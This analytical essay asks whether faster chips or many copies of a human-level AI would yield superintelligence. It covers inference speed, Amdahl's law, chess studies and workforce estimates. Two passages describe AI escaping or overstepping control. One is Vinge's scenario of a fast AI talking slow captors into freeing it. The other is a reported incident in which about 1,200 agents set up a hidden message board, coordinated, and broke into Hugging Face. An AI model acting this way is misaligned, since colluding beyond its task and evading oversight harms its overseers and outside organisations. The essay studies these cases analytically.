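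When fast mode came out in February 2026, it cost $150 per million output tokens, six times the normal price of $25 (Willison 2026, *Claude*). By late 2026, Anthropic charged $40 for fast output from a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. The company still recommended standard speed for long tasks that an agent does on its own, where a quick response matters less.

Chips that keep the weights in memory on the processor itself are faster still. This memory has very high bandwidth, but each chip holds little of it. Groq, one maker of such chips, fits about 230 megabytes on each, so a model with 70 billion one-byte weights needs more than 300 chips. A Groq chip has about 24 times the bandwidth of an H100, but Erdil found that Groq's service was generally only two to three times faster than the fastest service on NVIDIA chips. In *The Economics of LLM Inference*, the newsletter writer mlechner gives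 a larger advantage for Groq and its competitor Cerebras, often 5 to 10 times, but compares them with an ordinary H100 serving the same model. Both estimated speedups are far smaller than the difference in bandwidth.

A speedup of a few hardware generations looks possible in principle. Three doublings of Claude Code's median speed would give about 370 tokens a second, and five would give about 1,500. Davies and colleagues calculate that advanced stacked memory, on-chip memory or chips the size of a whole silicon wafer could sustain 1,500 to 2,800 tokens a second for one user, even with a context of 128,000 tokens. They conclude that 10,000 or more would require smaller models, shorter contexts or other changes to the algorithms. The thousandfold speedup in Bostrom's *FAQ* would require about 47,000 tokens a second, so by these estimates hardware alone could not deliver it for models like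 today's.

### What tokens per second leave out

These speeds are much faster than ordinary speech. People speak about 10,000 words an hour, according to the investment firm a16z, which is 3.7 tokens a second. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* puts human reading speed at 10 tokens a second. A person typing 40 words a minute produces less than one token a second. Claude Code's median speed is about 13 times that of speech, 5 times that of reading and 50 times that of typing.

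The model may not think 13 times as fast as a person. People do much of their thinking without words, and an expert may see immediately what a model needs a thousand tokens to work out. A token can also reflect very little thought. In the tests by Yuan and colleagues, instructions to other programs made up 51 to 64 percent of one model's output in four of the five sets of tasks.

A model can generate text quickly and still make little progress on a task. Yuan and colleagues gave data-analysis tasks to another model, Gemma, with its written reasoning switched off. It tried to edit files 2,757 times and failed 95 percent of the time, often repeating the same kind of mistake. It needed an average of 109 rounds per task, compared with 18 when it was allowed to reason first. A chip eight times as fast would have sped up these attempts without making them more likely to succeed.

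Tokens per second are much more useful for comparing the same program on different chips. If the program writes the same tokens on a new chip in an eighth of the time, it has done the same thinking eight times faster. The hardware argument depends only on this comparison, but the rest of the job may not speed up as much.

### Waiting for the rest of the job

An agent on a real task waits for programs to finish, web pages to load, experiments to run and people to reply. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the overall effect of speeding up only part of a job:

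speedup = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that gets faster, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose a job takes ten hours, eight for the model's thinking and two for everything else, so p is 0.8. If the model becomes eight times faster, s is 8. Its thinking then takes one hour and the whole job takes three, which is about 3.3 times faster. Even an infinitely fast model would leave the other two hours, so the job can never run more than five times faster.

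The share of an agent's running time spent waiting for the model varies widely. Yuan and colleagues found that it ranged from 71 to 98 percent across five sets of tasks and was lowest where agents searched the web. *AgentLens* (2026) also found that waiting for the model took the largest share of time in every agent framework it tested. But *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) covers ten applications, and some of them spent most of their time on other work. An agent that operated a desktop computer spent over 70 percent of its time on the simulated desktop, and another, Pi-AutoR, spent 90 percent running experiments.

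The next table applies Amdahl's law to these shares. It counts all time outside the desktop or the experiments as model time, which overstates the speedup from a faster model. The column for a model twice as fast corresponds to eight times the bandwidth under Erdil's cube-root rule.

| Job | Model's share of the time | Model 2 times faster | Model 8 times faster | Model 32 times faster | Upper limit |
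|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest share in Yuan and colleagues | 98% | 2.0 | 7.0 | 19.8 | 50 |
| Worked example | 80% | 1.7 | 3.3 | 4.4 | 5 |
| Lowest share in Yuan and colleagues | 71% | 1.6 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Desktop agent | 30% at most | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Pi-AutoR | 10% at most | 1.05 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

For most of these jobs, the first three doublings bring nearly all the possible gain. Only work that is almost entirely thinking, such as pure mathematics, would still gain much from the fourth and fifth.

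Better chips may also shorten the wait for an experiment if it consists of computation, and p should then include that time. An agent can also reorganise its work, for example by running ten experiments at once or starting another task while it waits. Amdahl's law describes a job whose parts stay the same, so it may underestimate what a capable system could do.

Other delays are harder to avoid. In *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, Sandberg explains that every task has a critical path, the longest chain of steps that must happen in order. Enough processors can add a million numbers in about 20 rounds by summing them in pairs. But a computer predicting how three planets move under each other's gravity has to calculate each set of positions from the one before. Similarly, if an experiment's design depends on the previous result, researchers have to wait for that result even if they can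 run ten experiments at once.

The physical world adds delays that no processor can shorten. Sandberg notes that signals already travel close to the speed of light and that large machines respond slowly to commands. A faster processor just completes more steps while it waits for a robot arm to move. People add delays too. In the logs that Zhu and colleagues collected, developers often took so long to read a reply, think and type that the provider had already deleted its stored copy of the conversation. If people spend half of a project's time checking the work, a faster model can at most double the project's pace unless they agree to check less.

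## Would a human-level mind that ran faster be a superintelligence?

If chips improved as much as Bostrom expected, and a human-level AI thought 8 or 32 times as fast as a person as a result, it would probably be a weak superintelligence in his sense. It could meet his strict definition only if extra thinking time can substitute for greater ability.

### What the extra time would buy

At 8 times human speed, a mind does eight years of thinking in one calendar year, and at 1,000 times human speed it does a thousand years of thinking. A computer also needs no sleep or holidays. A person who works full time works about 2,000 of the 8,766 hours in a year, so an AI that never stops does 4.4 times as much work even at human speed. That is about the same gain as doubling its speed twice.

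The table assumes that the work consists entirely of thinking. Its first row is based on *Expert intuition*, which reports that the most elite performers need roughly 10,000 hours, or at least ten years, of deliberate practice.

| Work | A person | AI at human speed, without breaks | 8 times faster | 32 times faster | 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 hours of practice | 10 years | 14 months | 7 weeks | 13 days | 10 hours |
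| A 40-year career | 40 years | 9 years | 14 months | 3.4 months | 3.3 days |
| A thousand years of working life | 1,000 years | 228 years | 29 years | 7 years | 12 weeks |

A faster mind could at least achieve sooner whatever one person of the same ability could achieve by thought alone. Andrew Wiles worked for about seven years before he announced his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A mind just like his, but 32 times faster, would have needed about 11 weeks. It would still have to wait five years for a five-year clinical trial, which it would experience as 160 years. *Superintelligence 5* mentions Bostrom's suggestion that a fast mind might cope with a slow world by being very small or by living in a virtual world, but neither would shorten the trial.

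Vinge argued that nobody could safely lock up a superhuman AI. He asked readers to imagine being prisoners in their own house, with captors who thought a million times more slowly. Over years of their own time, the prisoners could surely think up "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. The example depends on the size of the speedup. If a captor takes five minutes to reply, the prisoner has nine and a half years to plan the next message. With a speedup of 32 times, the prisoner has 2 hours and 40 minutes, and with a speedup of 8 times, only 40 minutes. The extra time is a real advantage in a negotiation, but people also have it whenever they can prepare and the other side can't.

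Some of the boldest claims about what speed could achieve concern brain emulations, which are detailed computer copies of individual human brains. The economist Robin Hanson describes an economy run by them in *The Age of Em* (2016). An emulation would have a person's full set of skills, and its owner could run it as fast as the hardware allowed.

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI theorist Marcus Hutter recounts Hanson's earlier argument about economic growth. The world economy doubled about every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years in the farming era, and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. If superhuman intelligence brought a similar jump, the economy might double every month or even every week. A monthly doubling would be 180 times as fast as today's, which lies between the two earlier jumps of 278 times and 60 times. But this argument assumes superhuman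 intelligence, so it can't show that fast human-level minds would be superintelligent. It also concerns the output of a whole economy, which can grow when there are more workers, even if none of them becomes smarter.

### The fast dog

Vinge doubted that speed was the important part. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of dog life, and he clearly expected the answer to be no. He added that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first. He thought most speculation about superintelligence was based on minds that were only faster, and that we could make the best guesses about the future by thinking about minds that were better as well as faster.

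In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh writes that a faster dog is still unlikely to play chess. He is arguing against the singularity, by which he means a point where machines redesign themselves and their intelligence grows exponentially. He quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker's remark that processing power "is not a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems". Walsh accepts that faster computers have helped AI, and he expected machines to surpass people within 30 or 40 years. But he argues that human intelligence also depends on years of experience and training, which a higher clock speed may not replace.

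A dog is a poor analogy for the human-level mind in Bostrom's argument. A dog can't learn the rules of chess, so running its mind faster wouldn't help it play. A human-level mind can follow the rules, plan ahead, and write down partial results to build on later, so more time can lead it to new ideas. People got from the first farms to computers with much the same brains, but that took many people and many experiments, so it is weaker evidence about what one mind could do alone.

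Still, the dog example shows that speed can't give a mind an ability it lacks entirely, and human minds may lack some abilities too. Hutter points out that people are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs more intelligent than worms, without being faster. He sees no good argument that humans are close to the highest possible intelligence.

Working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind at once, may be one such limit. Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) cites the psychologist Gary Klein's estimate that people tend to handle only about three causes and six steps when they imagine how a situation will develop. Running an emulation on a computer with more memory would not remove this limit, because human working memory doesn't work like computer memory. It may depend on how well a brain separates relevant from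 irrelevant information, which Sotala considers more a matter of software than of hardware. A faster emulation could take extensive notes and run through many small scenarios, but it would still consider only a few causes at a time.

Bostrom's 2014 book offers a way around such limits. According to *Superintelligence 5*, the book distinguishes the tasks a mind can do directly from those it can do indirectly, by first creating a different kind of mind. A fast mind might create a better one, so the two would be able to do the same tasks indirectly. This doesn't help the argument that hardware alone is enough, because a fast mind that designed a better one would be improving the software.

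### Speeding up the mind, the world or both

Hutter starts with an agent, meaning anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them. He then changes the speed of the agent, its surroundings or both.

| What runs faster | Thinking for each observation | Effect on the agent's decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and surroundings, equally | Unchanged | None |
| Surroundings only | Less | Better informed, less carefully reasoned |
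| Agent only | More | More carefully reasoned, less well informed |

If a mind and its environment speed up equally, nothing changes from the mind's point of view. If the computer running a simulated town of copied human brains became 32 times faster, the residents would notice only if they could see the outside world. Outsiders would get the town's inventions 32 times sooner, but the inventions would be no cleverer. Hutter adds that some discoveries, such as new physics, would be hard or impossible for people to make inside a virtual world.

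When only the surroundings speed up, the agent is like someone whose slow colleagues start answering quickly. It has more information for each decision, which helps until it can't process any more.

In the hardware argument, the agent speeds up while the world keeps its usual pace. Suppose an AI running 32 times faster than a person receives one laboratory result a day. It has 32 days of thinking time between results, in which it can check the data, compare explanations and choose the most useful next test. Hutter expects this to improve its decisions, but suspects there may be a limit to how much an agent can do with little information. If two theories both predict every result so far, the AI can't tell which is right, however long it thinks about those results.

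The program also has to use the extra computing to improve its answers. A program that always stops at its first answer would give the same answer sooner. Many AI programs produce a rough answer quickly and improve it as they keep running. With unlimited computing, some would find the best possible answer to simple search and planning problems. On realistic learning problems, Hutter says, they stop improving before they reach the best possible answer.

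Some tasks leave no room for greater skill. A perfect tic-tac-toe player never loses, and a faster computer would only let it make the same moves sooner. Chess could also be played perfectly by following every possible line of play to the end of the game, but this takes far too much computing to be practical. Players can therefore keep improving without ever reaching perfect play.

Those improvements can look large or small depending on the scale. Hutter gives perfect chess a score of 1, then converts each score I to 1/(1 − I). A player who improves from 0.9 to 0.99 goes from 10 to 100 on the new scale, and the new score rises towards infinity as the original approaches 1. Hutter thinks the original scale is more sensible, since the player has improved only a little. But he adds that a tiny lead might decide a contest between near-perfect players, as a split second can in sport.

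Nobody knows whether general intelligence has a similar ceiling within reach. Hutter favours defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and the mathematical version of this definition gives every agent a score between 0 and 1. He doubts that humans are near the top but can't rule it out. Minds at such a ceiling could differ only in their speed and the information they have.

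Walsh adds that many problems grow harder much faster than computers improve. If each additional item in a problem doubles the work, a computer 32 times faster can handle only five more items in the same time, and one 1,000 times faster only about ten. A better method can achieve much more than that, but speed helps a mind find one only if the mind is capable of finding it.

### Chess players with less time

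Chess offers a partial test of how much thinking time matters, because the same people play at different speeds. Chabris and Hearst (2003), a study discussed in the psychologist Fernand Gobet's *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, compared rapid and classical games between the same top grandmasters. The rapid games came from six editions of the Monaco tournament and averaged less than 30 seconds per move, while the classical games were played at about three minutes per move. The researchers used a strong chess program to identify blunders, which they defined as moves at least 1.5 pawns worse than the program's best choice.

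The grandmasters made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in classical games and 6.85 in rapid ones, so they made about 27 percent fewer blunders when they had more than six times as long to think. If each further sixfold increase had the same effect, eight times as long would prevent about 30 percent of blunders and 32 times as long would prevent about 45 percent.

Chabris and Hearst called the difference between fast and slow games "definite and substantial". Gobet disagrees, arguing that if skill depended mainly on looking ahead move by move, losing five sixths of their time would have hurt players much more. He thinks grandmasters rely heavily on recognising familiar patterns, which takes very little time. But he also warns that the measure is crude, because it counts only gross mistakes, while top players more often lose through many small errors, and because a few players may have made most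 of the blunders. Extra time could therefore help more than the 27 percent figure suggests.

Other evidence also suggests that chess players lose little strength when they have less time. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, studied matches in which the world champion Garry Kasparov played four to eight strong opponents at once, so he had much less time for each move. He performed only slightly below his tournament rating. With four more matches added, his median performance was 2682 on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results and the strength of their opponents. His performances varied a good deal, with the middle half spanning about 200 points. In the 2018 world championship, Magnus Carlsen won the deciding rapid games 3–0 with a quarter of the usual time. *A Tiebreak Win and the Problem of Draws* (2018) concludes that he plausibly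 played better in them than in the twelve slow games, though three games is a very small sample.

An older comparison suggests that speed helps less. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot wrote that world champion Max Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes, which is 180 times as long. Running 32 times faster, the amateur could do those fifteen minutes of thinking in 28 seconds, but would still understand the position less well than Euwe did after five.

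Looking ahead matters in hard positions. Campitelli and Gobet gave players complex positions and found that stronger players looked further ahead and considered moves faster. The figures for strong masters were sometimes ten times higher than in earlier studies. *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (2022) found that weaker players had more trouble with short-term tactics than with long-term strategy, especially under time pressure. More time should therefore help most where a player has to calculate exactly.

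These results are better evidence about eight times the thinking time than about 32 times, and they concern single moves by people who had already trained for years. Chess also favours a fast thinker because all the relevant information is on the board, so a player never has to wait for an experiment. But chess players can't take notes or test a move before they make it. An AI working on a proof or a program could do both, so extra time might help it more.

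### Learning faster than people do

A person with 32 extra years would use them to learn as well as to deliberate longer. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* distinguishes intelligence, or pure reasoning ability, from expertise, which comes from experience and training. To gain expertise, people need quick and accurate feedback on a task that is predictable enough to learn.

Read strictly, Bostrom's passage describes AIs that learn nothing new, so after 32 years of thought they would have only the skills they started with. On a looser reading, the program's design stays fixed but it can learn from experience, much as a person does, and running faster can then let it gain more skill in the same amount of real time.

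Sotala describes how much this varies between fields. In a 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau, weather forecasters, test pilots, chess masters and accountants were among the experts who performed well, while court judges, stockbrokers, intelligence analysts and clinical psychologists performed poorly. Weather forecasters face the same task every day and soon find out whether they were right, whereas intelligence analysts may never find out. If analysts thought 32 times faster, they could make 32 times as many judgements and still not know which were right.

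Fast feedback doesn't have to come from the outside world. Chess players improve by studying old games, predicting a grandmaster's next move and then checking it. Sotala thinks an AI could learn mathematics and software security largely from stored material, and much about social behaviour from online conversations, though physics would probably need new experiments. He estimates that versions of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, trained for perhaps a year in total. Lee Sedol, the champion it beat in 2016, had been a professional since 1995. That is roughly a twentyfold advantage, within the range of three to five doublings, but speed was only part of the reason for it. AlphaGo could also play against itself, because Go has exact rules, and could study many games at once.

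Extra thought can help even where feedback is poor. In a large forecasting tournament, the best participants, known as superforecasters, predicted political events 300 days ahead more accurately than the others did 100 days ahead. They broke each question into the different ways an event could happen and researched each one, which Sotala describes as slow and effortful. A faster mind could do this for every question. But small errors grow as a forecast reaches further ahead, and Sotala notes that for many kinds of prediction, a longer forecast needs exponentially more measurements. Thinking faster doesn't provide those measurements.

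Bostrom's strict definition of superintelligence includes scientific creativity, social skills and general wisdom, and speed would help with some of these more than others. An AI that ran 32 times faster and learned as people do could fit ten years of mathematical practice into two weeks, but in much of experimental science it would still have to wait for results. It could study recorded conversations at full speed, but it would have to test its social skills on people who answer at their usual pace. It would probably gain least in general wisdom, because years may pass before anyone knows whether a judgement was wise.

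## Would running many copies add up to a superintelligence?

A developer with one human-level AI can copy it as easily as any other file. The number of copies that can run at once depends on how much computing power the developer already has, so a large workforce of AIs might exist on the first day, before anyone builds a faster chip.

### Hardware left over from the search for software

Some early forecasters expected human-level software within a few decades of cheap computers matching the brain's computing power. Critics replied that people could have fast hardware and still not know how to write the program. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) asked what would follow if software were the last obstacle.

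Sandberg summarised their answer in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). Computers keep improving while researchers look for the right program, so by the time they find it, the hardware is much better than one human-level AI needs. The developer can immediately use this surplus, called a hardware overhang, to run many copies, or faster or larger versions. If the program arrived ten doublings after a machine able to run it became affordable, the developer could run 1,024 copies for the original price of one.

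Salamon (2011) applied the same reasoning to speed, suggesting that the hardware might already be able to run AIs that think far faster than humans. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) expected vastly superhuman AI to follow human-level AI, but did not assume that Moore's law would continue or that faster computers would mean faster thought. A large enough overhang makes both assumptions unnecessary, because the computing power already exists and each copy can think at the original speed. Bostrom (2014) also gives an overhang as a reason why AI might move quickly past human level.

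If hardware is the last obstacle, Sandberg expects the first human-level AI to run close to the limit of what its developers could afford, leaving little computing for copies. In the extreme case, one copy would use all of it, and three to five doublings of computing power would produce 8 to 32 human-level minds, about the size of a small research group. Developers also have good reason to use spare hardware before they reach human level if it improves their program, so a large surplus might not last until then.

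Today's language models fall between these cases, because training one can occupy a whole cluster of chips while running one copy takes only a small part of it. Training uses about three times as much computation per token as running the finished model. If a developer trains a model on 30 trillion tokens in 90 days, the same cluster could then, in principle, generate a trillion tokens a day. At Claude Code's median speed of 46.8 tokens a second, that is about 250,000 copies running continuously, or 25,000 if generating text uses the chips only a tenth as efficiently as training.

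Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* questions the common assumption that a developer will train an AI researcher on a large cluster and then run millions of copies on it. The cluster may not be available, because cloud companies use most of their computing to serve customers, and a developer may want its own cluster to train the next model.

### An estimate of twenty million researchers

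In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate how many expert-level AI researchers one leading company could run. OpenAI has enough run-time compute to produce about 10^13 tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models wrote an average of 5 × 10^5 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues count as one researcher's working day. Dividing the two gives the size of the workforce:

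10^13 tokens a day ÷ (5 × 10^5 tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10^7 researchers

If a researcher's day takes ten times more or fewer tokens, the answer ranges from 2 million to 200 million. The leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers.

The method comes from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025), which estimated that OpenAI could deploy 7 million, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Epoch estimated OpenAI's daily token output in two ways. The company had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100 chips for running models, enough to produce 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. Usage figures, including some 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day, suggested about 20 trillion. Epoch chose a median of 19 trillion.

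It is harder to say how many tokens equal a day of human work. If people think at 380 words a minute, an eight-hour day comes to about 240,000 tokens, and OpenAI could run the equivalent of 80 million workers. But GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for software tasks that take a person an hour, which lowers the estimate to between 2.4 and 24 million. Epoch also mentions an older method, which divides OpenAI's computing power by the 10^15 operations a second that a human brain may perform, and gives only about 100,000 workers. The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of 800, or almost ten doublings, so the choice of method changes the result more than a few generations of hardware would.

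The estimate of twenty million researchers describes about 2.5 million copies, each doing as much work in a day as eight human researchers. A copy that wrote 46.8 tokens a second all day would produce about 4 million tokens, or eight researcher-days of work.

The most important assumption is that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than today's. They might cost more because they are much larger or need far longer chains of reasoning. If software stopped improving, only better hardware could bring the cost down. The table shows how the estimate changes with running cost.

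| Cost of a researcher-day, compared with today's systems | Researchers at the start | After 3 doublings | After 5 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 20 million | 160 million | 640 million |
| 100 times | 200,000 | 1.6 million | 6.4 million |
| 10,000 times | 2,000 | 16,000 | 64,000 |
| 20 million times | 1 | 8 | 32 |

In the bottom row, the first human-level AI uses all the company's run-time compute. In the top row, the company has a very large workforce before any new chips arrive. On a fixed budget, three doublings would take roughly five to eight years at recent rates. A company that keeps buying more chips would reach three doublings sooner. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the computing capacity under construction could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. The table also assumes that the number of copies grows in proportion to computing power, which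 may not hold if memory bandwidth grows more slowly.

The estimate also assumes that all run-time compute goes to research and none to customers, whose payments help to buy the chips. The figure of 5 × 10^5 tokens is the amount the models wrote in up to eight hours, which doesn't show that they achieved as much as an expert would have.

Epoch's figure applies only to tasks that AI can already do, so it does not mean that OpenAI could replace 7 million employees. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds this distinction into a model of AI research. Efficiency is how much work a unit of computing does on a task that AI can perform, while capability is the share of tasks that AI can perform. More hardware multiplies the work AI does on the tasks it can perform, but doesn't increase the number of those tasks. There would be few tasks that a true human-level AI couldn't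 do, but there are many that today's systems can't, so it is misleading to read the estimate as the number of human-level minds that could exist now.

### What each extra copy adds

Doubling the number of researchers rarely doubles progress, because they duplicate some of each other's work and have to wait for each other's results. Economists often write the useful effort of N researchers as N^λ, where λ (lambda) measures how well the work divides. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the useful effort, but if λ is 0.5, it takes four times as many researchers to double it.

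| λ | 8 times the researchers | 32 times | 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.8 times the effort | 5.7 | 100 |
| 0.75 | 4.8 | 13.5 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 8 | 32 | 10,000 |
| 1.4 | 18 | 128 | 400,000 |

The last column compares 20 million AI researchers with a human staff of 2,000. Even at λ = 0.5, the AIs would do a hundred times as much useful work.

If every member of a team thinks eight times faster, the team does eight times as much thinking with no such loss. So whenever λ is below 1, extra speed helps more than the same increase in numbers. This comparison can also test whether a value of λ is plausible. Some forecasters have used 0.4, which implies that a thousand average researchers would achieve as much as one running 16 times faster. That seems very little for a thousand people.

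Historical data suggest a much higher value. Chan and colleagues average estimates by Ho and Whitfill (2025) for three areas of AI research and get λ = 1.40, which means that eight times as many researchers would do 18 times as much useful work. Specialisation in larger groups might raise λ above 1, but 1.40 is probably too high. Ho and Whitfill measured labour by counting people who had published in each area, which can miss people in neighbouring fields. Computing power also grew rapidly over the same period, and Chan and colleagues warn that some of the progress credited to research may have come from it.

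They add that nobody has tested these equations on very large workforces. The equations have been useful where research effort grew by a few percent a year, but a jump from 2,000 researchers to 20 million would multiply it by 10,000 almost at once.

The economist Philip Trammell (2026) argues that no fixed λ can hold at that scale. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a summary of his paper *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, he gives the example of a factory that makes robots. Today's engineers couldn't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, however many joined the team, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

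Trammell therefore proposes that, at any moment, the available methods for dividing, coordinating and combining research can use only a limited amount of effort, and any effort above that ceiling is wasted. If the ceiling were 100,000 researchers, a company with 20 million would get nothing from the other 19.9 million, and doubling that number three more times would add nothing either. Better tools can raise the ceiling, as an accurate simulator of the factory would by letting engineers test many changes at once, but inventing those tools also takes research.

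Trammell sees two main limits in AI research. Each training run or experiment includes a sequence of steps that extra chips can't shorten. Researchers also have to choose different projects, learn from each other's results and fit their work together. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Brooks's law to teams of people and AIs. According to this law, the communication burden grows with the square of the team's size. Ten people form 45 pairs, while eighty people form 3,160. Managers reduce this burden by dividing people into small groups, but then the groups have to coordinate with each other.

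New AI copies could start with everything the first one knew, and they could share code and experiment logs without years of education. Trammell expects these advantages to raise the ceiling a great deal, but only once. He still thinks automated research would greatly speed up innovation, but says researchers have barely studied where the ceiling lies. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and seeing when the extra agents begin to duplicate each other's work.

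The overhang argument has a related weakness. Sandberg explained slow progress in software partly by the difficulty of dividing up research, and doubted that 10,000 people working for one year could match 1,000 working for ten. In the equation above, this means λ is below 1. If extra people couldn't speed up the search for human-level AI much, extra copies may speed up later research less than their numbers suggest.

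### Groups of agents against single agents

Every copy of an AI is as good as the original, whereas a company that keeps hiring researchers eventually has to accept less able ones. But the copies also share the original's blind spots. Trammell writes that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

In many experiments, a group of AI agents does better than a single agent, but the group usually gets more computing as well. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) re-examined nine studies to separate the two effects. One of them, by Choi and colleagues (2025), covered 14 combinations of model and test. A single attempt was right 67.0 percent of the time, and a simple vote among five agents' initial answers was right 74.7 percent of the time. After the agents debated for two rounds, accuracy fell to 71.5 percent. The debate used more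 computing than the vote, yet discussion did not account for the group's advantage over a single attempt.

Across the nine studies, groups scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average than systems that made repeated attempts without discussion or had a matched budget. Groups beat a single quick attempt in 123 of the paired comparisons, but in 53 of those they had no advantage over repeated attempts.

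A simple model in *PACE* shows how discussion can make a group of agents less accurate. Suppose that in each round, 20 percent of the agents with a wrong answer switch to the right one, while 10 percent of those with the right answer switch to a wrong one. If 80 percent start out right, the group gains 4 percentage points and loses 8, so only 76 percent are right after one round. Further rounds at these rates move the group towards 67 percent wherever it starts, so discussion helps weak agents but makes strong ones less accurate.

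Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compared one agent with five kinds of group, given the same total budget of thinking tokens, on questions that require linking several facts. At 500 tokens, averaged over four models and two sets of questions, one agent was right 39.0 percent of the time, two debaters 38.0 percent, and agents that divided the question into parts 34.2 percent. Groups did better at 100 tokens, but that was too few for useful reasoning. At every larger budget, the single agent was the best or statistically tied with the best.

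Tran and Kiela offer a mathematical reason. Let C be everything one agent can see, M the messages that agents in a group pass on, and Y the correct answer. Since the messages are based on C, they can't carry more information about the answer than C does:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here I stands for how much information one thing gives about another. A perfect reasoner with access to everything would therefore do at least as well as one that saw only the messages. Real models, however, often overlook facts in long or cluttered texts. Tran and Kiela expect groups to catch up with a single agent there, because each member can concentrate on a smaller part. A large research project contains far more material than a model can use well at once, so groups should be more useful there than on short questions.

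Groups also have an advantage when their members know different things. If each of three agents holds one number and the answer is the sum, none of them can find it alone. A thousand copies that started out the same would have results to share if they ran different experiments. But they would have to use each other's results well. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested an open-weight model on problems that divided the evidence among several agents. Even after debating, the agents did worse than random guessing among the four possible answers.

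These experiments are good evidence that discussion among a few copies doesn't reliably produce insights that one copy lacks. But they involved small groups and mostly short questions, so they give little idea of what millions of capable agents could do on a project lasting years. The clearest sign that much larger groups can work together is a 2026 accident recounted by Chan and colleagues. About 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on cybersecurity tests set up a makeshift message board, coordinated their actions and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Nobody knows how far a single agent would have got with the same total amount of computation.

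Developers may find ways to make copies think differently from one another. Trammell expects that further training could eventually give AI teams more varied ways of thinking than human teams have. But such training would change the program, and the strict version of the argument changes only the hardware. Under that version, copies can differ only in their instructions and the work they have done so far.

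### Which definitions a large group would meet

Extra copies don't make any one copy faster or smarter, so a large group is neither a speed nor a quality superintelligence. Bostrom's 1998 definition also excludes organisations, but his reasons apply less well to copies of one program than to the scientific community. A group of copies could hold a real-time conversation through one copy. It could also give a task to a single copy whenever working together would make the result worse, so it need not do worse than one mind in any field. To meet the definition, the group would still have to be much wiser and more creative than the best people, and the experiments give little reason to think that numbers alone would achieve this.

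A large group of copies could more easily count as a collective superintelligence, which only has to vastly outperform existing systems across many general domains. Twenty million well-coordinated experts might qualify, since the world's largest employer has 2.1 million employees, few of whom are researchers. Thirty-two copies would not qualify, because many human organisations already have more experts than that.

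Genewein and colleagues explicitly allow a single superintelligence to consist of millions of instances. To meet their standard, those instances would together have to do more in about one year than tens of thousands of experts do in ten years. Under the N^λ rule, matching ten years of work by 10,000 experts in one year takes 10,000 × 10^(1/λ) researchers of the same ability. That is 100,000 if λ is 1, about 215,000 if it is 0.75, and 1 million if it is 0.5.

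If expert-level AI costs the same to run as today's systems, the 20 million researchers in the estimate exceed all three numbers without new hardware. If it costs 10,000 times as much, even five doublings leave too few researchers. Between these extremes, a few hardware generations could be enough for a group that fails the test to pass it. For example, if expert-level AI costs 100 times as much, the company starts with 200,000 researchers, which is enough only if λ is close to 1. Three doublings bring the number to 1.6 million, which is enough for all three values of λ.

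This calculation assumes that enough researchers can always finish ten years of work in one, which a single three-year experiment could make impossible.

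## How much better does an unchanged program get with more computing?

A faster computer makes an unchanged program more capable only if the program uses the saved time to find better answers. Researchers have studied this effect longest in board games, where they can run the same program on different machines and use its results to measure how much stronger it gets.

Chess players and programs have Elo ratings, and the difference between two ratings predicts the result of a game. If a player leads by D points:

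expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

A win counts as 1 point and a draw as half a point. Two equal players each have an expected score of 50 percent, and a lead of 100 rating points raises the stronger player's to 64 percent. According to *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012), an average club player is rated about 1500, national-level players are above 2000, and the world's ten best were then above 2760.

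A player needs a rating 382 Elo points above an opponent's to score 90 percent against them, since 400 × log10(0.9/0.1) = 382. If each doubling of computing adds 60 points, a program needs 6.4 doublings, or about 82 times as much computing, to score 90 percent against its former self. It would score 74 percent after three doublings and 85 percent after five.

### What a doubling adds in chess

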